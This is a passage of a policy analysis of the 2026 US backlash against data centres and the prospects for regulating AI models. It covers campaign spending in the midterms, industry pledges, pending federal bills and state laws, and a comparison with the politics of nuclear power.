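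Voters did not necessarily punish candidates for taking AI money. Groups that favour fast AI development spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million), and Republicans did badly almost everywhere as Democrats took control of Congress. Many of these candidates would have lost even without the industry's money.

Win rates can also overstate a political network's influence. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake told a newsletter that its candidates had won about 92% of their races. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so its win rate would also need to be split into safe and competitive races.

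The Senate race in Ohio is the best evidence that data centres themselves lost a candidate votes. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, spent millions on advertisements that called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Husted had courted the industry as lieutenant governor. Brown won, and the exit poll showed that voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed him (CBS News, 2026). But he also led heavily among people who thought the economy was bad, and across the country Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason magazine suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to attack. That may well be true, but the same pattern would appear if most voters cared more about other issues.

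Food manufacturers had done better in California in 2012, when they spent their money against a proposal rather than for a candidate.

### Pledges and public relations

Some companies have offered to address the public's complaints. In March 2026 the White House announced a "ratepayer protection pledge", whose signatories promise to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades that their data centres need. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed it, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. Companies have also promised training programmes, community funds and payment for water and other infrastructure.

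The pledge addresses a real grievance, since 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried that data centres would raise their electricity bills. If companies keep it, they will have responded to the backlash with more than persuasion. But the pledge is voluntary, and it does nothing about noise or the loss of farmland.

Others in the industry and in government think the main problem is messaging. The Republican Senate campaign committee urged AI companies to explain themselves better, and Hochul called that "tone deaf". President Trump said in August that data centres "could use a little public relations help". Several AI executives had told Axios earlier in the year that the negative opinions surprised them, because they considered AI as inevitable as the internet.

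Some evidence supports the messaging view. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres help to pay for schools and keep property taxes down, yet 51% of voters there believe that data centres make their tax bills worse. Better information might change some of those minds. But Virginia has more data centres than any other state, so its voters have had more chance than most to see what they are like, and the share who would be comfortable with one nearby has halved in three years. Brookings argues that the backlash reflects real worries about the economy as well as poor communication. Monsanto's failed advertisements in Britain also suggest that better messaging may not be enough.

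### Rules for the models

The main federal restraint on AI models is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

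Outside auditors would make this stronger than the chemical industry's early code, but it is weaker than the reactor owners' inspections, which were backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant. No federal agency has comparable power over an AI model.

Three bills in Congress would create one, but none was law on 4 December 2026. The newsletter Transformer compared them that day. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in force:

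- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

The existing binding rules come from elsewhere. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, which Bores helped write, the same year. The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further by requiring companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, and by allowing the European Commission to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. None of these laws requires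 companies to ask permission before releasing a model.

All three laws also came before the anger of 2026, so that anger can't have caused them. The public does want rules of this kind. In a University of Maryland survey in August 2025, 79% of Americans, including more than 80% in each party, favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government test before anyone uses them. But regulating models is a technical subject that few people follow, and Culpepper found that business usually wins on such subjects. State legislators who write bills about data centres hardly mention AI. Bernard notes that their bills deal with the buildings' practical effects, whatever the computers inside are for.

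### The five conditions, for buildings and for software

| Condition | Data centres | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Elite split | Yes, between the parties and within them | Partly, and the companies disagree as well |
| Small sunk investment | Yes, at a site where nobody has built | No |
| Access points | Many, including councils, governors and local ballots | Few, mainly legislatures, and courts once somebody has suffered harm |
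| Intermediary buyer that could refuse | No | No |
| High salience | High near a proposed site, moderate nationally | Low |

Politicians disagree about data centres in a way that fits Kolb's account. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports a Newsweek scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic). On data centres, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Trump promotes data centres, but a Republican won the primary for Wyoming's House seat after promising to "stop data centers".

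Much of this split seems to result from the hostility. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania spent years courting developers, then imposed new restrictions after his Republican opponent attacked him for it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the epicentre of AI development, but began pushing for limits in rural areas after similar attacks from a Democrat. Politicians in both parties had decided that being close to the industry was dangerous. If that continues, both parties may come to oppose data centres, as they came to oppose social media companies.

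The disagreement among AI companies over regulation is unusual. Anthropic has backed a network that wants stricter rules for AI, whereas Monsanto's competitors didn't fund candidates who wanted stricter rules for GM crops. A legislator who supports stricter AI rules can therefore point to a leading AI company on the same side.

Neither buildings nor software has an intermediary buyer like a supermarket. People open a chatbot directly, so no shop can take it off the shelf. An employer or a school can refuse AI tools, but only for its own staff or pupils, who can still use them at home. AI also has no cheap substitute, as GM soya had in ordinary soya. A company that gave up AI while its competitors kept it might fear falling behind.

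Data centres are therefore much easier to restrict than models. That matches the record so far, although there are so few cases that the match could be chance. Governments can still restrict software without a local site for opponents to contest, as Australia did with its age limit for social media.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Like reactors, data centres need a particular piece of land, a large amount of money and permission from public bodies, and delay is expensive because the money earns nothing in the meantime. In both cases, residents bear the noise and traffic while most of the profit goes elsewhere, the pattern Juma thought most likely to cause resistance. Opponents of both have used the same methods, including hearings, lawsuits and referendums.

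Demand is a major difference between AI and nuclear power. American utilities stopped ordering reactors when electricity demand slowed and money became scarce. In 2026 technology companies want more computing power than they can get and have invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that use will grow, so a company refused by one town has a strong reason to try another. If demand disappointed investors, opponents would get credit for cancellations that the market had caused, as anti-nuclear movements may have.

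Data centres are also easier to move than reactors. A reactor has to feed the grid its customers use, so Long Island's utility could not have built Shoreham in a distant state, whereas a model can answer questions from computers hundreds of miles away or in another country. Local bans therefore push data centres elsewhere unless so many places adopt them that sites run out. In the spring of 2026, Morgan Stanley's analysts thought public resistance was already becoming a "binding constraint" on construction. New York's order worried developers mostly because other large states could copy it.

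Governments also regard AI as strategic. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China", and many Republicans agree. Readers of Harrison's estimates raised a similar objection. The objection is serious, but strategic importance did not save every nuclear programme. Denmark gave up its plans for nuclear power although it was as exposed to the oil crisis as France. The argument about China also applies more strongly to a national ban than to one county's opposition to a data centre, which could be built in another county.

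The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on accidents. Alberto thinks the nuclear case "cuts both ways", because distrust of reactors lasted for decades but Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reinforced it. AI has had no disaster on that scale. Even the distrust of reactors has eased, and most Americans now support nuclear power again. Three Mile Island also did its clearest damage at Shoreham, where the county had a way to use the accident against the plant. After an AI disaster, frightened residents could press their council to refuse a data centre, but to restrict the model they would have to persuade a legislature or sue over harm already done.
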